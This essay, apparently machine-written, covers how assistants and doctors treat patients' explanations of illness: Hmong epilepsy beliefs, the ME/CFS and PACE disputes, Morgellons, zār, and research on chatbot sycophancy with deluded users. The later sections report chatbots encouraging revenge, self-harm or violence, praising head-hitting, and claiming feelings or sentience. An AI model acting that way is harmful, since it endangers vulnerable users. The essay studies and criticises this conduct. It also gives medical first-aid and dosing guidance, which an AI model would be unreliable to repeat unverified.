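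A clinician can therefore leave a family's account of the cause alone and still press hard for a treatment that prevents death or injury. For Lia's doctors, this would have meant accepting the shaman, the herbs and the lost soul, prescribing fewer drugs early on, and insisting on a daily anticonvulsant and emergency care for long seizures. The parents' beliefs about the drugs needed a different response, because the parents were acting on those beliefs. They were right that the drugs had unpleasant effects, and if a doctor had admitted this, they might have been more willing to listen when he said the drugs did not cause the seizures.

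Accepting a family's explanation can also hurt somebody. The Lees blamed Yer for slamming the door, and Hilt thought they treated her differently for a long time. Hilt told them many times that the door had nothing to do with Lia's illness, but they didn't believe her. It might have been easier to persuade them that Yer, who was a small girl, had meant no harm.

Nicol objects to treating medicine and Hmong tradition as equals in this case. Medicine can stop a seizure, and she asks whether it is worse for medicine to undo a tradition or to do so too slowly to save lives. She is right that the two aren't equal on the physical facts. But the doctors' better knowledge did Lia little good when her parents wouldn't give her the medicine. The hospital in Merced later chose to work with shamans and gave them badges to enter the wards. KQED's *From Heartbreaking Miscomprehension Comes New Understanding*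 reports that a local programme trained more than a hundred shamans, and that the training covered when to send a patient to a doctor. LitCharts says that Hmong patients have become much more willing to come in.

### A parent who writes about a spirit

Suppose a mother writes to an AI assistant: "My baby's soul ran away when a door slammed, and now a spirit makes her fall and shake. The hospital's medicine made her wild, so we stopped it. The shaman is coming on Saturday."

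The assistant can't see whether the baby is shaking now, test her blood or check on her the next day, and the mother may not write again. It therefore has to give the urgent advice before asking about the mother's beliefs. If the baby is having a seizure, she should lie on her side with nothing in her mouth while someone times it. The mother should call an ambulance if the seizure lasts five minutes, if another begins before the baby has regained consciousness, or if the baby is struggling to breathe. A baby with a fever who is limp or hard to wake needs to go to hospital even if the shaking has stopped, because an infection may be harming her.

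The mother should speak to a doctor that day, rather than waiting until Saturday, about how to restart the medicine, because stopping an anticonvulsant suddenly can itself cause seizures. She shouldn't give extra to make up for missed doses. The assistant should tell her that she may well be right about the wildness, because some of these drugs do cause it, and that the doctor may be able to change the drug or the dose.

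The assistant should ask whether the baby will have to swallow anything during the shaman's visit, because some herbs interact with anticonvulsants, but it needn't object to the visit itself. It can explain that a long seizure can injure the brain, whatever set it off. One of the nurses who visited the Lees doubted that they had ever understood this. A parent can accept it and still believe that a soul was lost. If the mother asks whether a spirit is really responsible, the assistant should answer that doctors trace seizures to bursts of electrical activity in the brain, and often can't find out why the seizures began.

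The woman in Lahore who blamed her dental medicine was mainly risking her own health, but here the risk falls on a baby who has no say in the conversation. That is a strong reason for the assistant to be firmer about treatment than it would be with an adult deciding for herself, though not a reason to lecture the mother about spirits.

An assistant could also supply some of what the hospital in Merced lacked. It could turn the mother's account into a short English note for the doctor, listing the dates of the seizures, the drugs she stopped and why, and requesting an interpreter and the simplest safe medication schedule. It could also translate the instructions on a medicine bottle into Hmong. A mistake in a translated dose could be dangerous, and mistakes may be more likely in Hmong because it has so little written text, so a pharmacist should confirm the dose with her through an interpreter.

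If she still refuses the medicine, the assistant should ask what worries her most about it and whether she would accept a different drug or fewer doses. It should keep reminding her when to call an ambulance. It can't negotiate for months as Hilt did, so it should help her find someone who can, perhaps a nurse, a grandfather or the shaman, by asking whose advice the family would listen to.

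## Chronic fatigue syndrome: when patients reject the psychological explanation

Lia Lee's parents blamed a spirit for her seizures, and her doctors looked for the cause in her brain. Many people with chronic fatigue syndrome have had the opposite disagreement with their doctors. They believed they had a physical disease, while the standard treatments were based on the theory that fear of activity and loss of fitness were keeping them ill. An assistant that defers to such a user adopts the more biomedical of the two explanations. An assistant that instead follows the advice that was official in England until 2021 may recommend a treatment that the current guideline rejects.

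### The illness and the theory behind its treatment

Chronic fatigue syndrome is also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis, and many doctors and researchers now write ME/CFS. *Initial findings from the DecodeME genome-wide association study* (2025) estimates that 67 million people worldwide live with its symptoms, about 80% of them female. It often starts after an infection, and only about 5% of patients recover fully. There is no diagnostic test, so doctors diagnose it from the symptoms and by ruling out other diseases.

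The main symptoms are disabling fatigue, unrefreshing sleep, trouble thinking or remembering, and post-exertional malaise. NICE's *Box 1 Severity of ME/CFS*, part of the treatment guideline for England, defines post-exertional malaise as a worsening of symptoms after physical, mental or emotional effort, even if the effort is very small. It typically begins 12 to 48 hours later and can last for weeks. A woman might get through a trip to the supermarket on Monday, feel fine that evening, and be unable to get out of bed on Wednesday. People with mild ME/CFS often keep their jobs by giving up everything else. Those with the most severe form stay in bed all day, and some need a feeding tube.

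The theory behind the older treatments is that no major disease is still at work. In this account, someone falls ill, rests and loses fitness. When they try to do more, they feel the stiffness and tiredness that any unfit person would, but they take these as signs of disease. They become afraid of activity, rest more and lose more fitness. Graded exercise therapy is meant to break this cycle by gradually increasing exercise. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), as used for ME/CFS, also encourages more activity but focuses mainly on the patient's fears and beliefs.

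The theory has some basis, since long rest does weaken people. But it gives a therapist a reason to discount a patient who reports that exercise makes her worse, because it predicts that she will misread ordinary tiredness. The Kleinmans' reading of dizziness as protest had a similar weakness. The fitness theory can at least be tested. If it is right, patients who exercise more should get fitter, and many should recover.

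### The PACE trial

The largest test was PACE, a British trial that published its main results in 2011. It enrolled 641 adults with mild to moderate illness at six clinics and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received specialist medical care alone. The others received the same care plus up to 15 sessions of CBT, graded exercise or "adaptive pacing", in which patients learn to stay within a limit on activity. The main outcomes were patients' own ratings of their fatigue and physical function after a year. The CBT and graded exercise groups had better ratings on both measures than the other two groups.

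The protocol that the investigators published in 2007 defined improvement and recovery more strictly than their later papers did. For recovery, the protocol required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the 2013 recovery paper required only 60. Patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so a patient's score could fall during the trial and still meet this part of the definition. Patients also had to report less fatigue and much better health overall, so probably few who got worse counted as recovered. But a score of 60 is only slightly above the average for one group of heart failure patients.

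Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked for the data under Britain's freedom of information law. The university refused, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release them. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018), including Matthees, applied the protocol's definitions to these data in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*.

| Outcome after a year | CBT | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
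|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, protocol definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, protocol definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Three of the investigators, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), reply in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that they changed the scoring on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, and before anyone analysed the data. They prefer their own definition of recovery because its results fit other studies and their clinical experience better. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, answer that a protocol is a contract and not a first draft. The critics have the better case on recovery, because researchers fix a definition in advance so that they can't choose one whose results match what their clinical experience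 leads them to expect.

The two sides also disagree about whether the protocol's improvement rates are statistically significant. The p-values against medical care alone were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for graded exercise. Wilshire and colleagues corrected for six comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.008, so neither result is significant. Sharpe and colleagues would correct for two, which gives a threshold of 0.025 and makes both results significant. Either way, about one more patient in ten improved with each treatment than with medical care alone, a modest benefit that some patients would be glad of.

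The benefit that patients reported from CBT and graded exercise may also not be real. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and those given CBT or graded exercise could read in their manuals that it was effective. The investigators' best answer is that the pacing group reported no such benefit, even though its members had found their treatment about as credible beforehand as the exercise group found theirs. But Wilshire and colleagues point out that only the CBT and exercise groups were told during treatment that they could recover fully. Results on measures that didn't depend on patients' ratings were mostly disappointing. After a year, the exercise group could walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group with medical care alone, but they were no fitter on a step test. Neither therapy reduced lost working days or benefit claims.

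The fitness result counts against the theory whichever definitions one accepts. If loss of fitness keeps people ill, a year of graded exercise should have made them fitter. It did not, so those who felt better must have done so for another reason.

Sharpe and colleagues are right that success with a behavioural treatment wouldn't make the illness psychological, and that similar therapies reduce fatigue in multiple sclerosis. But as well as helping people cope, the CBT in PACE encouraged them to see their symptoms as the result of anxiety, too much attention to the body, or lack of fitness. Patients who objected that the treatment came with a theory about them were therefore right that it did.

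### Why England withdrew graded exercise

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended both therapies in 2007 for people with mild or moderate illness. When it consulted on a new guideline, 74 organisations sent 4,037 comments, according to a NICE briefing (2021). In the final version, published in October 2021, NICE tells clinicians not to offer any programme that increases activity by fixed steps, or that assumes patients are ill because they are unfit and avoid exercise. Clinicians may still offer CBT to help people manage symptoms and distress, but not as a cure.

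NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that the committee relied on patients' reports of harm and its members' own experience as well as trials. The committee rated the trial evidence for both therapies as low or very low certainty. NICE recommends energy management instead of graded exercise, with patients planning their activity to avoid setting off post-exertional malaise.

Three clinicians resigned from the committee before publication. Fifty-one specialists, including several PACE investigators, later raised eight objections, detailed in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* (White, Abbey and colleagues, 2023). One is that NICE made post-exertional malaise compulsory for the diagnosis and then marked down trials that hadn't required it. In eight CBT trials, about 85% of participants had the symptom, and it made no difference to how well the therapy worked.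 The specialists also object that NICE judged PACE by its follow-up at two and a half years, by which time 44% of participants had received further therapy, and ignored the clearer results at one year.

Their objection about harm is the most serious. In pooled data from ten trials, patients were no more likely to get worse with graded exercise than with the comparison treatments, although more of the exercise patients dropped out of follow-up (11% against 7%). NICE gave more weight to interviews and surveys, which may attract people who have had a bad experience. But trials have a selection problem too. A person who can't leave her bedroom can't attend 15 sessions at a clinic, and someone who has already relapsed after exercise has good reason not to volunteer.

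The critics also say that graded exercise in the trials was flexible and set by agreement with the patient, and that NICE therefore banned something good therapists don't do. *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* uses the trial's own manual to argue that the increases in exercise were fixed. Part of this dispute is about what the name "graded exercise" refers to. Even the critics agree that simply telling patients to exercise more may make them worse.

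In *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*, Barry, Kelley and colleagues defend the guideline as the product of a thorough review. The evidence looks too weak to support confidence on either side. A 2022 review that the critics cite found small to moderate benefits from CBT and exercise, but it rated the evidence as weak and found too little of it on patients who meet current definitions. Energy management has hardly any trial evidence. Still, withdrawing graded exercise seems to me a reasonable precaution, because the likely benefit is modest and a bad relapse can last for weeks.

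### Genetic evidence since 2025

In August 2025 the DecodeME project compared the DNA of 15,579 people with ME/CFS in Britain with that of 259,909 people without it. All the patients had a professional's diagnosis and reported post-exertional malaise. The groups differed in eight regions of the genome. Three of these lie near genes that respond to infection, and one seems to share its cause with chronic pain. None of the eight appeared to share a cause with depression or anxiety.

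DecodeME (2025) explains that these differences point to causes of the illness, not effects, because DNA doesn't change when a person falls ill. But each difference has only a small influence. In the region with the strongest result, each copy of the common variant raises the odds of ME/CFS by about 10%, which is too little to diagnose one person. The eight results failed to replicate in other health databases once the team corrected for the number of tests, perhaps because those databases define the illness more loosely.

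Newer work adds to this but doesn't settle it. *Biological Insights from Genome-Wide Association Studies and Whole Genome Sequencing of [ME/CFS]* (Maccallini, 2026) combined DecodeME with data from American veterans, for a total of 19,470 patients. *Research* (Jefferies, 2026), a news item from the ME Association, describes a September preprint that reports seven replicated associations. The preprint used only 1,268 patients, and earlier studies of about that size gave results that didn't hold up. ME Research UK's *Research identifies “shared biology” across five fatigue-associated illnesses* covers a study that links ME/CFS with long COVID, multiple sclerosis, rheumatoid arthritis and post-traumatic stress disorder. Post-traumatic stress disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis, so shared biology doesn't prove that an illness isn't psychiatric.

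The genetic results are good evidence against the idea that ME/CFS is just depression under another name. They don't refute the fitness theory, which is about why people stay ill, not why they became ill. Someone could inherit a weak response to a virus, catch it, and then stay ill through inactivity. The step test in PACE is better evidence against the fitness theory.

### Is this epistemic injustice?

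The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as knowers. Ross White and colleagues describe the two forms she distinguishes. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone too little credit because of prejudice, as when the police disbelieve a man because he is black. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack a shared concept for something that happens to them, as women did before anyone spoke of sexual harassment. Havi Carel and Ian Kidd have extended the idea to illness. They argue that clinicians easily assume sick people are too upset or confused to be reliable, and that medicine has few ways to take account of what patients know from living with a disease.

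Patients with ME/CFS have met with disbelief. NICE found this was a common theme in research on their experience, and critics of its guideline accept that professionals may not take these patients seriously enough. But a doctor who doubts a patient's theory of the cause isn't necessarily prejudiced. A woman who has been ill for ten years knows better than anyone what happens to her two days after a walk, though she has no such advantage in knowing whether a virus, her immune system or her muscles are responsible.

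The charge is strongest where it concerns exertion. The PACE protocol defined post-exertional malaise as "feeling ill after exertion", which would also describe an unfit person after a run. This definition left out the delayed onset and long recovery, the features patients most wanted doctors to notice. This isn't quite Fricker's second form, because patients already had the concept that was missing from the trial. But the effect was similar, since a questionnaire can't record relapses if it has no question about them.

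Patients had some voice in PACE and in what followed, although a tweet quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* accuses the trial of "completely ignoring the patient voice". *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* recounts that the charity Action for ME helped design the trial and that the charity's chief executive sat on the management committee. It also says the trial included a pacing group because the charity's members had called pacing the most helpful approach. Patients later obtained the data and helped to change the guideline, which took sick people years of work.

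Patient groups can also silence their members. *When Sounds Hurt and Voices Aren't Heard* (Ammari, 2026) discusses misophonia, a condition many doctors don't recognise, in which everyday sounds such as chewing cause distress. One sufferer, Ashley, joined a private Facebook group run by a physician, who banned her after she shared research suggesting that the condition was partly psychological. Someone with ME/CFS who found CBT helpful could be banned from some groups for saying so. An assistant that assumed every patient rejects psychological explanations would also dismiss that person's experience.

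So the concept describes how doctors treated many patients' reports of relapse. It can't establish what causes the illness, because people can be unjustly disbelieved and still be wrong.

### Morgellons

People with Morgellons report crawling or stinging sensations, sores that won't heal, and fibres coming out of their skin. Mary Leitao, an American mother, named the condition in 2002 after finding fibres in her young son's skin. Thousands of people recognised their own symptoms online. Like people with ME/CFS, they were convinced they had a physical disease and angry that doctors considered it psychological.

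The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated and published its results in 2012. Its researchers found 115 people with these symptoms among the members of a large health plan in northern California. They examined some of these people, took skin samples and analysed the fibres. Most of the material was cellulose, probably from cotton clothing. The researchers found no infection and no sign of an environmental cause, and many of the sores looked like the result of scratching or insect bites. They noted that the condition resembled delusional infestation, in which a person is certain that parasites are living in their skin.

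The patients' misery was real. More than half rated their health as only fair or poor, and 70% reported chronic fatigue. A few researchers still attribute Morgellons to the bacteria that cause Lyme disease, but most dermatologists don't accept this. The CDC study can't exclude every possible cause, but it makes the patients' explanation of the fibres very unlikely.

### What could have told them apart?

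Imagine a doctor in 2007 with one patient of each kind. Many of the signs she might have relied on would not have helped her tell them apart. Both patients were sure of their explanation, had found others online who agreed, and had normal test results. Most of her colleagues would have doubted both. Expert opinion offered some guidance, but experts have been wrong about whole categories before, as when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder.

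Asking what each patient's account predicted would have been more useful. The Morgellons patient said her body was producing fibres, and a laboratory can check this by comparing a fibre with cotton. The ME/CFS patient said she got worse a day or two after exertion. A doctor could check this too, by asking her to keep a diary or testing her on two consecutive days, though few did.

A 2006 study by Ian Hickie and colleagues followed 253 people in and around the Australian town of Dubbo from the time of a confirmed infection. Six months later, 11% met the criteria for chronic fatigue syndrome. The severity of the original infection predicted who would stay ill, but psychological factors didn't. Nobody had comparable evidence for Morgellons. The study was a good reason to take seriously patients' account of how their illness began, though it didn't show what kept them ill.

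The doctor could also have considered the harm that each possible mistake could cause. The ME/CFS patient might miss a modest benefit if the doctor wrongly accepted her warning about exercise, but might spend weeks in bed if the doctor wrongly dismissed it. Accepting a Morgellons patient's explanation could lead to months of antibiotics, or to the patient using bleach or insecticide on her skin. None of this would have shown what causes ME/CFS, but it would have justified believing one patient about exertion while doubting the other about fibres.

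### Old advice in a language model

A language model trained on text about ME/CFS has learned from a great deal of old advice. The English guideline recommended graded exercise for 14 years, and leaflets, textbooks and news stories repeated it. Its training text may also include the 2021 guideline and the arguments over it, but the older advice is still in there too.

Developers have built long COVID chatbots that rely on selected documents instead. *Demo* (2025) describes one approach to choosing them. The chatbot in *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) searches eight consensus documents, divided into 395 passages, and retrieves the 25 that best match the question. Limiting the search to selected documents should keep outdated leaflets out of its answers. But whoever selects the documents decides which side of a dispute the answers support. The chatbot would advise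 against graded exercise if the collection included the 2021 guideline, but might not if it included the critics' paper.

These projects don't show what a general-purpose assistant tells someone with ME/CFS, and good evidence on that is scarce. Researchers could easily test this by asking several current models whether to exercise more, in prompts that mention "ME", "chronic fatigue syndrome" or "long COVID". They could count how many answers recommend fixed increases and how many ask about delayed relapses. They should also count the opposite mistake, telling the user that genetics has proved the illness is purely physical, which a model could make through sycophancy or by repeating a headline.

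Suppose a user writes: "I've had ME since a virus two years ago. My doctor says I'm just unfit and should add five minutes of walking every week. Is he right?"

The assistant should say that experts disagree about treatment and explain how. The English guideline has advised against fixed increases like this one since 2021, while some specialists still support exercise that therapist and patient adjust together. Both sides agree that simply pushing people to do more can make them worse. The assistant should ask what happens in the two or three days after a longer walk. If the user gets worse each time, they shouldn't add the five minutes, and the assistant can help them write a short note to the doctor with dates and symptoms. If the user doesn't get worse, they may not have ME/CFS, and they could ask the doctor what else might explain the tiredness.

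The same question matters for people with long COVID. Depending on the study, 13% to 45% of them meet the criteria for ME/CFS, so advice to rest or to exercise could be wrong for a large share.

If the user asks what causes the illness, the assistant should say that nobody knows yet, that infection and genes both seem to contribute, and that the evidence for the fitness theory is poor. It shouldn't rule out depression just because the user dislikes psychological explanations. A third of the DecodeME patients had also been diagnosed with depression, and they could need treatment for it whatever caused their ME/CFS.

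A user who writes about fibres in their skin needs a different factual answer. The assistant can accept that the itching and sores are real and urge the user to have a doctor examine both. It should say that most of the fibres the CDC analysed in such cases were cotton or a similar material, and warn the user not to put bleach or insecticide on their skin.

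## Spirits, voices and delusions: when agreeing with the user does harm

Someone with delusional infestation is certain that they have parasites, but the people they live with usually don't believe it. On the Iranian coast of the Persian Gulf, a fisherman may be just as certain that a harmful wind has entered his body, but his neighbours believe him and attend the ceremony held for him. Although a laboratory would find no evidence of either the parasites or the wind, psychiatrists treat the two cases differently.

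They do so because of a rule in the DSM. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) quotes the manual's current definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". According to the paper, the belief must also be implausible and make no sense to people of the same culture, which excludes articles of religious faith. When diagnosing a psychotic disorder, clinicians should also not count any symptom that is a culturally sanctioned response.

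The rule applies even when the shared belief is false, because otherwise a psychiatrist could diagnose whole congregations as delusional. A man who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old because his church teaches it is mistaken, but he isn't deluded in this sense.

### Zār

In much of northern and eastern Africa and parts of the Middle East, "zār" means a kind of spirit, the illness it causes, and the ritual that calms it. People in southern Iran think of the spirit as a wind. A possessed person may shout, sing, cry or bang their head against a wall, or may withdraw and stop doing their usual work. In *Zār Spirit Possession in Iran and African Countries*, Mianji and Semnani (2015) warn that clinicians who don't know the belief may mistake zār for psychosis.

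In the Sudanese village that the anthropologist Janice Boddy studied, people attributed illness to many causes and suspected a zār spirit only when headaches, sleeplessness, fertility problems or other symptoms wouldn't go away. In southern Iran, most leaders of the zār ritual want the patient to try a doctor first. If that fails, the patient stays for up to a week with a leader, who washes them in seawater and rubs them with herbs and spices. Then people gather and play drums, changing the tune until the patient's head and shoulders begin to shake. From this, the leader identifies the spirit and asks what it wants, which may be prayers, a piece of bamboo or an animal sacrifice. The spirit never leaves for good, so the patient joins the others who have been through the ritual and attends their ceremonies from then on.

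Researchers disagree about why people take part. John Kennedy, who studied Nubian ceremonies in Egypt, noticed that the spirits often wanted jewellery, new clothes or expensive food, which the possessed woman's husband was expected to provide. I. M. Lewis saw possession as a way for women to cope with their low position, while Boddy emphasised fertility, for which villagers held women responsible. None of these explanations fits southern Iran very well, because the most common victims there are poor people such as fishermen.

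Under the DSM's rule, a shared belief in the wind isn't a symptom, but the person may still have symptoms that need a doctor. Kennedy's list of common symptoms includes loss of appetite and a strong desire to die. Some leaders in Iran also believe that injections agitate the zār, which could keep a sick person from treatment.

### Meditators and their teachers

Solomonova and colleagues interviewed 68 Western Buddhist meditators who had had difficult experiences with meditation, along with 33 meditation teachers and clinicians. Thirty-three of the meditators, about half, described at least one "delusion-like" idea. The researchers chose this cautious term because some of the ideas, such as an insight into a past life, are ordinary in traditional Buddhism. The meditators were recruited because they had had difficulties, and most were white converts, so the study can't show how common such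 ideas are among meditators in general.

A 23-year-old American on his fourth ten-day meditation retreat began to have visions of sacrificing himself to save mankind. When a recorded talk mentioned a tree, he took it as a personal message to sit under one, as the Buddha had. He marched into the hall, pointed at a teacher and declared "I am!", which he believed was a code word. The teacher suggested a hospital. An assistant drove him there but let him decide whether to go in, and he refused because he thought the trip was part of a test. His parents later found him under a tree in the lotus position. The ideas faded over six months, and he never received a diagnosis.

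His ideas came from Buddhism, but his Buddhist teacher still thought he needed help. Buddhists have their own concept of a meditator going wrong. An eighth-century scripture important in East Asia lists 50 "demonic states". In one of them, a meditator imagines he is a saint and looks down on the Buddhas.

Another case shows why clinicians can't apply the DSM's rule by checking beliefs against an approved list. A woman in the Tibetan tradition felt that a teacher had come to inhabit her and was showing her how to practise. Tibetan texts describe such inner teachers, and people can regard them as a sign of progress, so a psychiatrist who looked up the belief might have found nothing wrong. But she was becoming less stable. Her actual teacher judged the inner teacher's guidance invalid and potentially dangerous, and the woman came to agree.

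Fit with the person's culture was only one of 11 criteria that people in the study used to decide when someone needed help. Others included distress, loss of functioning, how long the experience lasted, and whether the person could still doubt it. One man felt an "energy" that moved his body and taught him things. It once led him to the edge of a balcony, where he realised that it wanted to fly and that he would die if he let it. He stepped back and decided he couldn't always trust it. He later became a spiritual teacher and has never seen a psychiatrist about the energy. His belief is at least as strange as the inner teacher, but he could question it when it put him in danger.

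### Voices in three cities

Culture may also affect what an illness feels like. In *Differences in voice-hearing experiences of people with psychosis in the USA, India and Ghana* (2015), the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues interviewed 60 people who heard voices and met the criteria for schizophrenia. Twenty lived in San Mateo, California, 20 in Chennai and 20 in Accra.

The Americans tended to use diagnostic labels and were more likely to report violent commands. None of them described the voices as mainly positive, but half of the people in Accra did, and many there said they heard God. In Chennai, 11 of the 20 heard relatives, who often told them to do household tasks. The researchers suggest that Americans think of the mind as private and so experience a voice as an intrusion, while people in the other two cities find it easier to relate to the voices they hear.

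The study interviewed only 20 patients from one city in each country, so its results can't be generalized to whole nations. It also relies on interviews, and the voices may have been more alike than the patients' descriptions of them. Even if the differences are real, they don't show that a kindly attitude makes voices kinder, because people with milder voices may find them easier to like.

Everyone in the study had a serious disorder, including those who liked their voices, so a friendly voice doesn't prove that someone is well. But if a user calmly mentions hearing their dead grandmother, an alarmed response may frighten them. The assistant would do better to ask what she says, whether she ever gives orders, and how the user feels about her.

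### Nineteen users and their chatbots

The mistakes described so far come from too little respect for what other people believe, but a chatbot can also defer to a user's beliefs too much. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the conversations of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by using a chatbot, according to their own reports or those of relatives. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

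Nine of the logs involve grand pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involve discussions of whether the AI is sentient. One man believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend and talked of killing the company's employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

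The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "claims to be sentient", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it had feelings or consciousness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

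The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in others.

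These logs can't show how often chatbots cause delusions or whether they caused these ones, because the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Gemini's coding matched the human majority on 77.9% of a test sample, and it sometimes failed to distinguish role-play from sincere belief. Conversations tended to last longer after romantic messages, but falling in love may lead a user both to write such messages and to keep chatting. The logs do show what the chatbots said to people in serious trouble, and much of it is alarming whatever caused the trouble.

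### How many users are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT has since passed 900 million users, about 630,000 of whom would show such signs at that rate.

OpenAI warns that the estimate may change substantially, partly because such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is really in this state, and that a detector catches every such user but also wrongly flags six of the other 9,999. It would report a rate of 0.07%. Although it would be right about more than 99.9% of the healthy users, six of every seven people it flagged would be healthy. A real detector could also miss people who never mention their beliefs to ChatGPT.

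The number doesn't measure harm done by chatbots either. Solomonova and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of people have psychotic symptoms at some time, so some users would show signs of psychosis in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) adds that definitions are broad and that nobody can yet separate the cases a chatbot caused from those it worsened or merely coincided with. OpenAI also doesn't explain how its detector treats a user who says that a zār has possessed her.

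### The same distress with and without a delusion

To find out how a delusion changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to compare conversations that are otherwise nearly identical. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users in *Lost in Delusion*. They collected 40 reports of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, and based 30 fictional users on them. Each had one of three beliefs: that the chatbot loved them, that it was conscious or godlike, or that they themselves had a divine mission.

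A language model played the user in conversations of 16 turns. The user began with small talk, became increasingly distressed, and in the last four turns revealed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. The model played each fictional person once with the delusion and once without it. The team also varied how fast the distress grew, which made little difference, and tested several sets of chatbot instructions. This produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

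Another model scored each reply on three measures. The first was how far the chatbot went along with the delusion, from 0 (it challenged the belief) to 2 (it endorsed it). The second was how far it enabled harm, also from 0 to 2. The third was whether it urged the user to get help from a professional or from other people. Five trained people rated a sample of the replies, and the model's scores matched their ratings fairly well on all three measures.

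With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. These figures include both replies that endorsed the belief and replies that carried on without addressing it. The next table covers the last four turns, when the user was in danger.

| Model | Urged help, no delusion | Urged help, delusion | Went along with delusion (0–2) | Enabled harm, delusion (0–2) |
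|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% | 1.21 | 1.29 |

The weaker models failed even though they recognised the distress. When the team told four of them to assess it before replying, they rated it at the highest level in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion, almost as often as in those without one. The messages with a delusion also contained at least as much vocabulary linked to suicide as the others, according to a word count.

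The open models gave their worst replies to religious delusions. In one conversation, a 26-year-old man from a Somali family described hitting his head to discipline his body, as he thought the prophets had done. OLMo called this "beautiful and profound". When the same man described hitting his head but left out the religious explanation, OLMo strongly urged him to call someone. He had also said that he no longer needed to go to the mosque to learn such things, which suggests that the praise did not respect his faith, though it may look that way. To respect his tradition, OLMo could have asked what people at the mosque would think.

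The use of simulated users makes the results somewhat less certain. They were instructed to respond to agreement with excitement or deeper conviction and never to correct the chatbot's claims about itself. This probably widened the gap between the models, because a chatbot that agreed early then faced a more deluded user. Real people may be more ambivalent, and real conversations are often much longer. The study also left out delusions of persecution, which are among the most common.

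### How agreement builds up

The usual explanation for such replies is sycophancy, which training on human feedback can encourage because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Aquilina and colleagues cite experiments, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Aquilina and colleagues tried to find out which kind of sycophancy is harmful. They had a model label 1,200 turns for three habits: accepting the user's premises, validating the user's emotions, and hedging instead of giving clear guidance. Then they compared the length of each unbroken run of a habit with whether the chatbot urged the user to get help in the final turns. Chatbots urged help less often after long runs of emotional validation, whether or not the user was deluded. Accepting premises had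 opposite effects depending on whether the user was deluded or only distressed. After four or more such turns in a row, chatbots urged help for 60% of distressed users but 24% of deluded users.

The researchers think each turn a model leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to object later. This is plausible because a model predicts its next reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement. But the analysis combined all six models. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 rarely accept a delusion and nearly always urge the user to get help, while Qwen and OLMo do the reverse, so the pattern could partly reflect differences between models rather than a buildup during the conversation.

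Nicholls and colleagues have better evidence because they varied only the conversation history. One of them had played a depressed man called Lee in a long chat with GPT-5, in which Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers gave five models the same test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns of Lee's chat, or with all 116, and people rated the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall and tended to get worse with more history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective with more history. These two models sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies, as if they had written them, so that Lee wouldn't experience the change as a betrayal.

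So a model doesn't have to start agreeing with a user's delusions over a long conversation. Whether a model is proprietary or open doesn't explain much about its safety either, since Gemini and Grok are proprietary too. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that training data matters more, in particular whether it rewards a model for comforting someone while refusing to endorse their belief. They didn't train a model to test this.

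### Comfort without agreement

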